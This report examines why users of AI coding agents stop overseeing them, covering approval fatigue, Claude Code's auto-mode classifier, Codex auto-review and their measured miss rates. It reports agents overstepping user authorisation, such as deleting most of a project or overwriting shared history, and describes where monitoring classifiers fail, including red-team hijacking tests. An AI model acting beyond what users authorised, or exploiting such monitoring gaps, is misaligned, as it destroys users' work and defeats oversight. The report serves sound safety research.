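# Why burdensome oversight of AI agents makes users disengage, and how control can be shared to fit their expertise

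## What overseeing an AI agent asks of its user

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, such as running commands, editing files or using a web browser. Unlike a chatbot, which stops after answering a question, an agent keeps going until it finishes the task or the user ends the session. As *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) explains, a large language model receives the user's request and a list of available tools, then produces a "tool call", a structured instruction such as one to read a certain file. A surrounding program, the harness, carries out the call and returns the result to the model, which then produces the next call. One session may involve hundreds of these rounds. Coding agents such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor are the most common agents on users' own machines and have millions of users.

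AI agents can delete files and send emails, and they make mistakes. Developers therefore rely on human oversight, in which a person, in most products the user, monitors, approves, corrects or stops what an agent does. Oversight is effective when it finds and corrects the agent's errors. But users can click, scroll and feel in charge without catching any errors, and those who find supervision too burdensome tend to do this.

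### One task from start to finish

Suppose a user wants an agent to tidy a folder of receipts and email an expense report to the accounts department. Syracuse University's *Claude Cowork*, a guide to Anthropic's desktop agent, lists making an expense report from photographed receipts as a typical use. The user points the agent at a folder and describes the result they want, and the agent makes a plan and works through it.

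Oversight starts with permissions, before the agent does anything. The user decides which folders the agent can open, whether it can use the email account, and how often it must ask. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely*, the help page for the same product, describes a mode in which the user approves actions manually, one in which the model itself screens each action for safety, and one in which nothing checks the actions. The last two are forms of auto-approve, in which the agent acts without asking the user about each action. Choosing these settings takes a minute or two, but to choose well the user must know what is in the folder and guess what the agent will need, which is hard to get right. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, and in 42% of the cases with actual or demonstrated harm, the damage reached beyond the project the agent was working on.

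The agent then proposes a plan: sort the receipts by month, remove duplicates, add up the totals, write the report, and send it. The user can read this in perhaps a minute, but judging it takes domain expertise, meaning knowledge of the subject of the task. For example, two receipts for the same amount from the same taxi firm may be one receipt photographed twice or separate receipts for a journey there and back. If the user can also edit the plan, the user and agent are co-planning.

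Once the work begins, the user may see permission prompts, which are requests to allow or refuse one action before the agent takes it. Answering forty prompts at five seconds each takes little more than three minutes. The larger burden is that the prompts are spread over the whole job, so the user cannot go and do something else. Many also show a command in a programming language, which an accountant may well lack the technical knowledge to read. Tool experience (how long or how often a person has used agents) may help here, though it is distinct from knowing about receipts.

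The user can also watch the agent work. Most agents display a trace, which is a record of their steps, reasons and screenshots. Watching takes as long as the agent's work does, and Anthropic advises users not to expect to validate every command, but to look for odd patterns, such as the agent opening files that nobody mentioned, and to stop the task if something seems wrong. Stopping takes a second, but taking over takes longer, because the user first has to work out what the agent has already moved and deleted. Passing control from agent to user, or back, is called a handover, and some products build it in. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives the example of Amazon's Bedrock Agents, which can return a proposed action to the user, who changes its details before it runs. In shared control, the user and agent each decide or do part of a task and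 can pass parts to each other.

Finally, the user can check the result by opening the folder, comparing the totals with the receipts and reading the report. A thorough check may take nearly as long as writing the report by hand, and it comes too late to prevent actions the agent cannot undo, such as sending the email to accounts.

Few people do all of this. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 69.2% said they interrupt, redirect or stop the agent while it works, and 52.3% said they check the result once it has finished.

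### Why the job falls to the user

Only the user knows what they wanted, and often no one else is there to oversee the agent. Vendors also place the responsibility with the user. Anthropic, for example, reminds customers on its help page that they "remain responsible for all actions" taken on their behalf. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that the same person must pursue a goal of their own while authorising the agent's steps, judging their accuracy and foreseeing their consequences.

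These roles conflict. A control-room operator is paid to watch the plant, but someone who uses an agent usually does so to save time, so every minute of supervision reduces the benefit. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees, who described having to click something every ten seconds, said that it "kind of defeats the point of being faster".

### Three burdens, and how people put them down

Users sometimes get too many approval requests. Zhong and colleagues describe users who turn on "YOLO mode", a nickname for unlimited auto-approval, to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. Auto-approval played a part in 80 of their 290 reports. Because these are reports of things going wrong, they can't be used to estimate how often auto-approval ends well.

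Users sometimes have too much to read. An agent's trace mixes reasoning, tool calls, plans and output, and Mitchell and colleagues note that the trace grows faster than a person can meaningfully review it. Hallsworth, in *Who wants to be the human in the loop?*, cites a Boston Consulting Group study of 1,488 workers that linked a high degree of AI oversight with 12% more mental fatigue.

Sometimes the user cannot judge a request, even when it is short and such requests are rare. A prompt to run a Python set-up script looks routine, but a user who approves it authorises whatever code the script contains. Uninformative prompts contributed to 31 of Zhong and colleagues' reports. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) makes the more general point that the information a user needs to judge an action may not be in the action itself. For example, attaching a file to an email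 can be harmless or disastrous, depending on what the file contains and who receives it.

These burdens are worth distinguishing because relieving one can leave another unchanged or make it worse. A longer explanation in each prompt makes the action easier to judge but gives the user more to read. Halving the number of prompts doesn't help the user understand the ones that remain.

Disengagement means ceasing to exercise oversight, and its least visible form is approving without reading. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 47.7% believed they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third (33.6%) said they had become less careful over time. This decline in attention as permission prompts are repeated is known as approval fatigue. These figures are self-reported, and people seldom overstate their own carelessness.

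Users can also turn the control off. One Cursor user in Zhong and colleagues' collection disabled delete protection so that the agent could clean up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. Hospital staff who faced frequent false alarms likewise came to ignore them and in some cases disabled them on purpose, according to *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review of research on patient monitors. Users also disengage by looking away from a running agent or giving up the tool altogether.

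Users who switch prompts off may still be overseeing the agent, though. Some of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees gave blanket approval but denied the agent access to credentials and sensitive code. A user who does that and then checks the result carefully has moved oversight to another point in the task.

### How much careful checking catches

Suppose an agent displays 1,000 permission prompts over several weeks, and 10 of the proposed actions would do harm (a base rate of 1%). A careful user refuses 8 of the 10 harmful actions (a hit rate of 80%) but also mistakenly refuses 99 of the 990 harmless ones (a false-alarm rate of 10%). Only 8 of the 107 refusals, or about one in thirteen, prevent harm.

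A user who approves everything unread makes more correct decisions than the careful user, 990 out of 1,000 compared with 899, but lets every harmful action through. The approval rate alone is also a poor measure of attention, because the careful user approves 89% of the prompts, not far from the 93% that Salerno and colleagues cite for users of Claude Code.

Engineers also use "false alarm" to mean an alarm that goes off when nothing is wrong. In that sense, 990 of the 1,000 prompts are false alarms, however the user responds to them.

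A hit rate of 80% may be too high. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports an experiment in which one group of participants approved or rejected an agent's actions one by one. Each person's set included seven actions that went beyond what the agent should have done. The group approved 96 of the 238 such actions it saw, so its hit rate was about 60%. Someone at work may go weeks without seeing one, and presumably looks less carefully than participants who saw seven in one session.

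### Candidate explanations

The simplest explanation for why people stop checking is habituation, in which people pay less attention to a signal as it repeats, whether or not it is useful. If this is the main cause, attention should be highest when a prompt is new and fall from there, and changing the prompt's appearance should restore some of it.

A related idea is that users disengage because errors are rare. People learn how often an alarm turns out to matter and adjust how often they respond to match, which psychologists call probability matching. If so, users would keep reading a prompt for years if it often caught real problems, but would soon stop if it was right only once in a hundred times.

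An overloaded user may be willing to check the agent's work but have more to check than time and concentration allow. Their attention should then recover when the load falls, even if the prompts stay the same.

Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output even when it is wrong, can affect even a single unhurried decision. Mitchell and colleagues describe a related effect called anchoring, in which people agree with a system more readily if they see its answer before forming their own. Hallsworth suspects that language models make this worse because their fluent, suitably hedged explanations sound as if somebody had already checked them.

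Users who stop checking may be making a sensible choice. Herley (2009) made this argument about ordinary computer security in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, saying that experts who complained about weak passwords and ignored warnings were treating users' time as free. If an attack hits 1% of users a year and each victim spends ten hours clearing up, the average loss is 0.98 seconds per user per day, so advice that takes longer than that to follow each day wastes more time than the attack does. In general, advice is worth following only if the effort it takes is less than the reduction in the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the harm. Warnings about website certificates did especially badly on this test because, as far as Herley could determine, every one that users saw was a false positive.

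The same calculation applies to the 1,000 prompts. If a harmful action takes ten minutes to repair, then careful reading, at a base rate of 1% and a hit rate of 80%, saves an average of 4.8 seconds per prompt. A user who needs ten seconds to read each prompt would lose time by doing so. If the harmful action takes five hours to repair, reading saves an average of 144 seconds per prompt and is worthwhile. A sensible user would therefore check more carefully when the stakes are higher, and 76.6% of Salerno and colleagues' respondents say they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges.

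However, Herley's conclusion only partly applies to AI agents. Banks reimbursed most of the fraud losses he discussed, but nobody reimburses a user for a wiped folder. Where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether the damage was recoverable, 40% of it was not. The user also has to know roughly how likely and how large the harm is. Herley complained that nobody had such data for passwords, and new users of an agent know little more about its risks.

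The last explanation is about how supervision affects the supervisor over time. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes process plants where automatic systems had taken over the routine work and left operators to monitor them and step in when something failed. Bainbridge wrote that skills fade without practice, so an operator who has only watched for months may have only a beginner's skill when taking over a plant that is behaving abnormally. Operators who only watch also lack an up-to-date understanding of what the process is doing. Those who controlled a plant by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to develop one.

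Bainbridge cited laboratory studies showing that even highly motivated people cannot pay effective visual attention to a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. Making operators keep a written log did not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. She also called it "an impossible task" for operators to check a computer's decisions when the company had installed it because it made better decisions than they did. Mitchell and colleagues apply the argument to AI agents and conclude that oversight wears down the overseer.

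Bainbridge's operator has too little to do, while the user with forty prompts has too much. Hallsworth stresses that both problems can affect the same person on the same day and call for nearly opposite remedies. Several of the explanations can also hold at once, so separating them requires a study designed to do so. Few such studies exist for AI agents, but there is an older one in medicine.

### Repeated alerts in primary care

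When a clinician prescribes a drug or opens a patient's record, the software may display an alert about a dangerous interaction or an overdue vaccination. Clinicians dismiss most of these alerts. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) investigated whether overload or desensitization, their term for habituation, better explained the dismissals.

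From January 2010 to June 2013, 112 clinicians (93 physicians and 19 nurse practitioners) at a network of community health centres in and around New York City received 1,266,325 reminders about recommended care and 326,203 drug alerts. A typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders a year and accepted around a fifth of them, and received about 1,000 drug alerts a year and accepted fewer than 1%.

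To test overload, Ancker and colleagues compared clinicians by amount of work (patients and visits per year), complexity of work (alerts per visit and how many illnesses the patients had) and the share of alerts that were repeats. A repeat was the same alert to the same clinician about the same patient in the same year. The researchers used repeats as a proxy for uninformative alerts because they could not review more than a million alerts by hand. Repeats made up 26.2% of a typical clinician's reminders and 31.8% of the drug alerts.

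Clinicians' likelihood of accepting a reminder did not depend on their amount of work. It dropped by 30% with each additional reminder per visit, and by a further 10% with each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats. Clinicians who received more reminders per visit than the median accepted 15.8% of them, while those below the median accepted 26.7%. Clinicians who had dismissed a reminder the first time dismissed later repeats 87.9% of the time, compared with 51.9% for those who had first accepted it. The patterns for drug alerts were similar but statistically weaker, because acceptance was already so low that it could hardly fall further.

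To test for desensitization, researchers followed six newly introduced reminders month by month. Only one showed an early peak and then a fall. It reminded clinicians about flu vaccination for patients over 65, many of whom had probably been vaccinated elsewhere by late in the season.

Ancker and colleagues conclude that the evidence favours overload from uninformative alerts in complex work and does not support desensitization. Their evidence against desensitization is weaker than their evidence for overload. They tracked only six reminders, and the clinicians already saw so many alerts that their attention may have had little further to fall. In contrast, an earlier study they cite found that the response to alerts about recruiting patients to a clinical trial fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks. The main results are also correlations between clinicians, so they cannot show that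 removing an alert would make anyone more attentive. Nor can they show how many of the dismissals were mistakes, since many were surely correct.

The finding that carries over to agents is that the number of requests, and the share that bring nothing new, predict how people respond better than their workload does. Timing probably matters as well. *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* reports interviews in which clinicians described quickly dismissing alerts that appeared just as they opened a chart for some other purpose. One participant felt no fatigue because the alerts were so poor that staff had stopped relying on them. A user who reports no trouble with an agent's permission prompts may also have stopped relying on them.

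The comparison between clinical alerts and permission prompts has limits. A clinician who dismisses an alert relies on their own judgement about a patient they have just examined, while a user who clicks through a permission prompt relies on the agent's judgement about an action the user did not choose and may not understand. Because inattentive clinicians dismiss alerts and inattentive users approve prompts, a low acceptance rate in a clinic corresponds to a high approval rate for an agent.

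Showing fewer repeats, as Ancker and colleagues suggest, is also riskier with AI agents. A second reminder about the same patient's vaccination is nearly identical to the first, but two prompts to run the same program may cover different actions. Zhong and colleagues explain that one program can do different things depending on its arguments and the environment it runs in. A user who ticks "don't ask again" on the first prompt therefore approves the later ones without seeing them.

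## Claude Code: from approving every action to automated screening

Until August 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked its user by default to approve each file change and each shell command (a typed instruction to the computer's operating system), but not to approve reading files. Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* (2026) pointed out that this limited unattended work and could interrupt long tasks.

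Users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts according to Anthropic's March 2026 engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, published in August 2026. Anthropic does not explain how it calculated either figure. It also launched an alternative to the prompts between the two dates, and users who switched to it no longer had prompts to answer, so the increase doesn't show that users became less careful.

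Many users also gave standing permission for some commands by writing allow-rules. An allow-rule names a pattern, and the agent runs any matching command without asking. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written at least one allow-rule for shell commands, and the share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. A narrow rule, such as one for running a project's tests, removes a prompt that almost everyone would approve.

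Most of the rules were broader than that. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% covered interpreters such as Python. An interpreter runs whatever program it receives, including one the agent has just written, so these rules allow practically anything. Anthropic's wording doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with rules. If they are shares of all users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule had let the agent run almost anything.

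Anthropic also reports that 62% of users had either clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command or used bypass mode, which removes almost all prompts and safety checks. This combined figure is hard to interpret because the two choices differ greatly in how much they allow. The share of interactive sessions that started in bypass mode is clearer, at 25%. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* recommends bypass mode only for isolated environments where the agent cannot damage the user's machine, and Claude Code shows a warning box that makes users accept responsibility the first time they use the mode. Anthropic does not report how many of these sessions ran in isolated environments. Its figures also combine beginners and experienced users, whose habits may differ.

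### Why a 97% approval rate is hard to interpret

Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users click through by reflex. They may well, but an approval rate is weak evidence of how much attention users pay, as the earlier example of 1,000 prompts showed, and it is even weaker when danger is rarer. If one proposed action in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of all actions, and a user who approves everything unread approves 100%.

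By this standard, Claude Code's users refused more often than safety required. At a refusal rate of 3%, they refused 30 of every 1,000 prompts. If only one of those 1,000 prompts was dangerous, at least 29 of the refusals had some other reason. For example, the user may have noticed that the agent's approach was clumsy, or remembered something the agent needed to know.

Anthropic contrasts permission prompts with the plans Claude Code can propose before it changes anything. Users rejected 39% of those plans, thirteen times the rate for single actions, so they do give considered answers to some of Claude Code's questions. A plan is presented once, in ordinary language, and concerns a choice the user cares about, while a permission prompt may be the fortieth that day and show a command the user can't read.

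But rejecting a plan doesn't mean the same thing as rejecting a single command. When Claude Code presents a plan, the user can approve it or keep planning and say what should change, so rejecting a plan is the normal way to improve it. Plans probably need changing far more often than single commands do. If so, users would reject plans much more often even if they read both equally carefully.

### One dangerous command in each of 1,053 sessions

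Anthropic tested whether people read the prompts by showing them one they should refuse. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment built for the study rather than on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured.

Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approval did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed. Planted errors like this can also be used to check overseers routinely. Anthropic then compared the testers' answers with those of auto mode, in which a classifier (a second AI model) makes most of the approval decisions instead of the user.

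The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 of the 1,053 sessions (13.6%), while the classifier blocked it in 937 (89%). Testers who saw the command early in a session refused it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had answered 50 or more prompts. The classifier's block rate stayed flat regardless of session length.

The fall from 17% to 5% is consistent with approval fatigue, but it could also have another explanation. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, some early and some late, so the comparison is between different people. Anthropic does not say whether it randomized the timing. If it didn't, the late group may have included more people who click quickly, because they get through more prompts.

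Fatigue also cannot explain most of the misses. About 83% of testers approved the dangerous command even when it came early, so showing fewer prompts might not raise the catch rate above about 17%. Some testers may not have understood the command. Others may have learned from the first few prompts that the requests were always harmless, or reasonably decided that nothing in a test environment was worth protecting.

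People did far better in the experiment on permission policies described earlier, where they caught about 60% of the actions that went too far. But reviewing was their main task, while Anthropic's testers had coding to do. The actions also differed, so the two rates can't be compared directly. Still, the gap is large enough that the testers' 13.6% should not be taken as a general measure of human attention.

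Anthropic does not report how many different dangerous commands it used to measure the classifier's 89% hit rate. If it used only a handful, the classifier's 1,053 verdicts amount to far fewer separate judgements. Anthropic also does not report how many harmless commands the classifier would have blocked in the same sessions. A reviewer who refuses everything catches every dangerous command, so a hit rate means little without a false-alarm rate. The March engineering post gives a false-alarm rate for an earlier version of the classifier.

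### What the person adds to the classifier

Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that the person approved and allowed 6 that the person refused. The other figures in the table follow by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

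If the person and the classifier had both reviewed every command and either could stop it, they would have stopped 943, compared with 937 for the classifier alone. Their combined catch rate would have been 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone and 13.6% for the person alone.

The person adds so little partly because testers and the classifier tended to miss the same commands. Testers refused 14.6% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5.2% of those it allowed. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands it missed, instead of 6.

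The extra safety takes a great deal of time. Human review made a difference for about one in every 175 dangerous commands. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, someone must answer about 175,500 prompts to stop one more dangerous command. At five seconds per prompt, that takes around 244 hours. This is too much time for most work, though it might be worthwhile where one mistake could set a company back by months. The estimate assumes that reviewers are no more careful than these testers.

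### How auto mode works

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* announced auto mode in March 2026 as a research preview for customers on the Team plan, who had to switch it on. A case from Anthropic's incident log illustrates how it works. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on a project's code, and copies can exist both on the user's machine and on a server shared with colleagues. The agent listed the branches on the server, selected those that fitted a pattern and went to delete them.

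In auto mode, Claude Code first checks each action against the user's rules, which can allow it, forbid it or require a prompt. According to Anthropic's *permission modes* documentation, these rules settle most of the cases they cover. But Claude Code suspends very broad allow-rules, such as "allow every Python command", while auto mode is on, because otherwise the commands most able to cause damage would never reach the classifier. It restores those rules when the user leaves auto mode.

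If no rule applies, Claude Code lets the agent read files and edit most files inside the project folder without further checks. Developers usually keep a project under version control, software that stores earlier versions, so they can review and undo these edits. Listing the branches only reads information, so that step also goes ahead.

Most other actions, including the command to delete the branches, go to the classifier. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools returned. Anthropic withholds the explanations so that the agent can't argue the classifier into a bad decision. When its engineers tried including both the explanations and the results, the classifier did worse.

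The check has two stages. The first is a quick yes-or-no judgement that clears most actions. Anthropic tuned it to err toward blocking, and anything it flags goes to a slower second stage, where the model reasons before deciding. In this example, the classifier should block the deletion because the request was vague, the action is irreversible and the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

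By default, the classifier also blocks changes to live systems, mass deletion in cloud storage, new access permissions for people or programs, and transfers of sensitive data to outside services. It treats the working folder and the servers already linked to the project as trusted, and everything else as external until the user or an administrator lists it as trusted.

Users can lift many of these blocks in conversation, but only by naming both the action and what makes it dangerous. Saying "you can force-push" (overwrite a project's shared history) is not enough, because it doesn't identify the branch. Users can also add restrictions, such as "don't push", which hold until they withdraw them. But the classifier rereads the conversation at each check, so a restriction can be lost if Claude Code condenses a long conversation and drops the message that contained it, which can't happen to a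 written deny rule.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually looks for a safer way to do the job. It might delete only the local branches or ask the user which branches they meant. The user sees a notification and can approve the blocked action from a list to let the agent retry it.

After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, auto mode pauses and permission prompts return. If the user approves the action in the prompt, auto mode resumes, so the user may take over for only a single decision. The prompt may reach someone who has been doing something else for an hour and, like Bainbridge's operators, doesn't know the current state of the work. In automated runs with nobody to ask, the blocked action doesn't run and the agent continues with the rest of its task. In March, Claude Code ended such runs instead.

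The user can still ask for a plan and approve it before work starts. But auto mode also encourages the agent to keep going, so it stops less often to ask what the user meant.

### The new default

On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans. Users who had already set a different default kept it, although Claude Code might ask them once whether to switch. In *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code*, Vonk (2026) remarks that a default also applies to everyone who never thought about it. He had deliberately chosen auto mode in June, when he moved all his work to it and also gave up the planning step.

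Before this change, users who wanted fewer prompts had to write a rule, click "don't ask again" or start the agent in another mode. Now users who want to approve actions by hand have to select manual mode, although this takes only one keyboard shortcut. Even in manual mode, prompts for many shell commands include an option to approve the command and switch to auto mode, which users see just when the interruption is most annoying.

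In September, Enterprise customers and those paying for direct access to the models still started in manual mode. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team plans, extending the change beyond coding. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), checked against the software on 12 November, lists auto mode as the starting mode for interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan. Automated runs and organisations with settings for American health-privacy law still start in manual mode.

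### What the classifier gets wrong

In March 2026, Anthropic measured how often the classifier blocks harmless actions and how often it lets dangerous ones through. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, it blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. At that rate, it would take about 5,000 actions for false blocks alone to reach the limit of twenty. False blocks are more frequent when the classifier has no information about a company's own servers and treats them as external.

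Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 real overeager actions, in which the agent was trying to do the user's task but went beyond what the user had authorised. The classifier missed about nine of them (17%). With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The classifier also missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data where it should not go.

Using both stages makes the classifier block fewer harmless actions but miss more overeager ones. With the quick stage alone, it would have missed only 6.6% of overeager actions but wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless ones, around twenty times as many as with both. Anthropic accepted more misses so that the agent could work unattended for long periods, which would be impossible if one harmless action in twelve were blocked.

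In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected that an action was dangerous but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. One user had said "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed change to the code). The classifier treated this as consent to overwrite the project's history, which the user had never mentioned. Anthropic had found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

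People also caught some of the 52 cases. Anthropic collected the cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone or something had flagged it afterwards. So at least some people using the ordinary prompts on their own work notice when an agent goes too far. Cases collected this way can't show how often people fail to notice.

Anthropic has strengthened the classifier since March. Apollo Research, an AI safety company that worked with Anthropic on a two-week pilot, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work. The classifier missed 12% of these attacks before the changes and 7% after. Anthropic warns that the attacks were more malicious than anything the agent would do unprompted, so the 7% is not an estimate of the miss rate in everyday use.

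### People who see only the blocked actions

In auto mode, the user mostly hears about actions that the classifier has already blocked. The 13.6% from the study does not predict how well people handle these, because the testers encountered one unmarked dangerous command among many harmless ones. A blocked action comes with a warning and is much more likely to be dangerous.

Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are dangerous. At the March rates, the classifier would block about 8 dangerous actions and 40 harmless ones. The user would be alerted to about 48 actions instead of 10,000, and one in six would be dangerous instead of one in 1,000. If people match their attention to how often a warning turns out to matter, they should check these 48 more carefully than ordinary prompts.

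Users might still review the blocked actions poorly. Five in six blocks would be mistakes, and a user who keeps seeing harmless actions blocked may start approving them without checking. The user may also have lost track of the task, or may accept the classifier's decision out of automation bias. Anthropic's study tested none of this, because its testers reviewed ordinary prompts without help from the classifier.

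Reviewing blocked actions, however carefully, does not show users what the classifier allowed. In the study, auto mode would have allowed 116 dangerous commands without asking the user for approval. A user relying on it could have noticed them only by watching the agent work or checking the result.

### Flagged sessions from real use

Anthropic also compared the two modes in real use. From May to June 2026, it examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, only from accounts that had agreed to let it use their data. An AI model graded each session from 0 to 10 on how severe any harm was and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Overwriting a scratch file would score 0 for severity, deleting rows from a live database 7, and leaking a company's entire source code 10.

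Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm of severity 7 or above that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Auto mode had the lower rate at every level of severity that Anthropic tested.

Auto mode was still optional in those months, so the people who chose it may have been doing different work from those who approved actions manually. Anthropic advised users to review high-stakes changes by hand, and anyone who followed that advice would have used manual approval for the work in which an error counts as severe. Manual sessions could therefore contain more serious harm even if manual approval were the safer method.

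The percentages are also hard to interpret because they cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged an auto mode session because the agent tried something dangerous and the classifier stopped it, that session would count as harmless. Many such sessions would lower the auto mode percentage. Anthropic gives neither the number of sessions in each group nor the rate at which its systems flagged them, so outsiders can't tell whether this happened.

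Some actions in "manual approval" sessions may also have run without anyone approving them. Nearly half of command-line users had allow-rules, many of them broad enough to let almost anything run, and those rules apply in manual mode. Anthropic does not say that it excluded such sessions. If they were included, the comparison is partly between a classifier and no check at all. It still helps in deciding what most people should use, because it reflects how they behaved, but it doesn't measure careful review.

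### Auto-review in Codex

OpenAI reached a similar design for Codex, its coding agent. By default, Codex works inside a sandbox, a restricted area where it can read files, edit a specified folder and run local commands. It must ask for approval to do anything outside the sandbox, such as connecting to the internet. In April 2026, OpenAI released a mode in which a separate AI agent answers these requests in place of the user. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, this mode changes only the reviewer, so the sandbox keeps the same limits.

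*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) argues that frequent approval prompts make users less safe. Frustrated users switch to a mode with no restrictions, write rules that allow too much, or approve commands they don't understand. A sizable minority of OpenAI staff allowed every command beginning with "python". One employee had given Codex standing permission to start a second copy of itself with the checks turned off.

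In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no review. Under manual approval, each of the other 720 would have interrupted somebody. Instead, the reviewing agent approved 713 and denied 7. After four of the denials, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

The reviewing agent approves 99% of what it reviews, more than the 97% that Anthropic takes as a sign of inattention in people. Yet in OpenAI's tests, the same system refused 90.3% of artificial cases in which the agent under review had exceeded its instructions.

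Trębacz and colleagues do not claim that the system guarantees safety. In their tests, people and AI systems sometimes misled the reviewing agent into approving a command, and the agent never examines what happens inside the sandbox. But the sandbox limits the damage even when nobody is paying attention, which is an advantage over relying on a reviewer for everything.

### Who did the testing

Anthropic produced or paid for all the main evidence in favour of auto mode, and it has a commercial interest in the result. The same August article promotes long unattended runs and reports that auto mode users on Anthropic's business plans produce about 25% more pull requests. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a companion article from Anthropic, adds that Claude Code now works nine times longer between interruptions. Anthropic published enough of the study's counts for readers to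 rebuild the table, and it reported its own 17% miss rate in March, but outsiders cannot check the commands, the testers' instructions or the session data.

People working on their own code might catch more than the study's testers did, because they know what a normal command looks like and have something to lose, or less, because they have deadlines and no evaluator. A moderate error in either direction would not close the gap between 13.6% and 89%. The safest reading is that the classifier outperforms people who approve prompts while doing other work. The study did not test experts reviewing attentively, so it cannot show that the classifier outperforms them.

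Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test whether hostile text could hijack an agent that reads it. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But Anthropic's latest models resisted nearly as well in bypass mode with no extra safeguards, where an average of 0.09% of attempts succeeded. The models' own resistance therefore explains almost all of the result, and the test shows very little about how much protection auto mode adds.

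The programmer Simon Willison, an independent commentator, accepts in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, and finds it obvious that clicking "OK" every few steps won't make anyone safe. He also points out that the classifier missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about hijacking. He is looking for ways to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm, which would protect him from dangerous actions that either a person or the classifier misses.

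### What people still check by hand

In March, Anthropic described switching to auto mode as a large improvement for people who skip all permission prompts but "arguably a regression" for those who check every action carefully. In August, it still recommended that users review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

Some of the customers in Vorwerck's article already divide their work this way, though Anthropic selected these satisfied users, so their examples don't show how common the practice is. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, uses auto mode for all the code he writes but switches it off when the agent reviews a colleague's work for him, so he can read each review before it goes out. Evan Magnussen at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, set auto mode not to approve emails or chat messages to other people. Both men decide what to control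 by whether it reaches other people, rather than by its technical difficulty.

Before auto mode existed, Zhou had started building his own version. It sent each pending action to a small AI model, which approved the routine 90% and passed anything sensitive to a person to decide through the company's chat system. Auto mode usually lets the agent look for another approach before asking the user, which reduces interruptions but also leaves the user fewer decisions.

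Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at the payroll company Gusto, switches out of auto mode when a session touches live infrastructure and verifies each tool call by hand. He weighs the time he would save against the mistakes the agent could reasonably make and how catastrophic they would be, which is close to Herley's calculation for security advice. His sessions last about twenty minutes, so he doesn't have to keep approving actions all day. He also knows the systems well enough to judge what he is approving, and a user without that knowledge could check each call the same way and catch far fewer mistakes.

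## A laboratory study of missed defects in agent-written code

Auto mode removes most permission prompts, but the user still has to judge the agent's code. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied how well people do this. They interviewed 12 people about their everyday use of AI, then ran an experiment in which 36 people wrote Python programs with a coding agent whose code sometimes contained planted mistakes. The agent edited the code directly and never asked for permission, so approval fatigue cannot explain the mistakes participants missed.

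### When people check less

The 12 interviewees were students and working professionals who regularly used generative AI for tasks such as programming, writing and learning. They said they checked its work less when little depended on the result, when they were short of time, and when the AI had done well before. One checked an AI system's work at first, then stopped once it seemed to be doing a good job.

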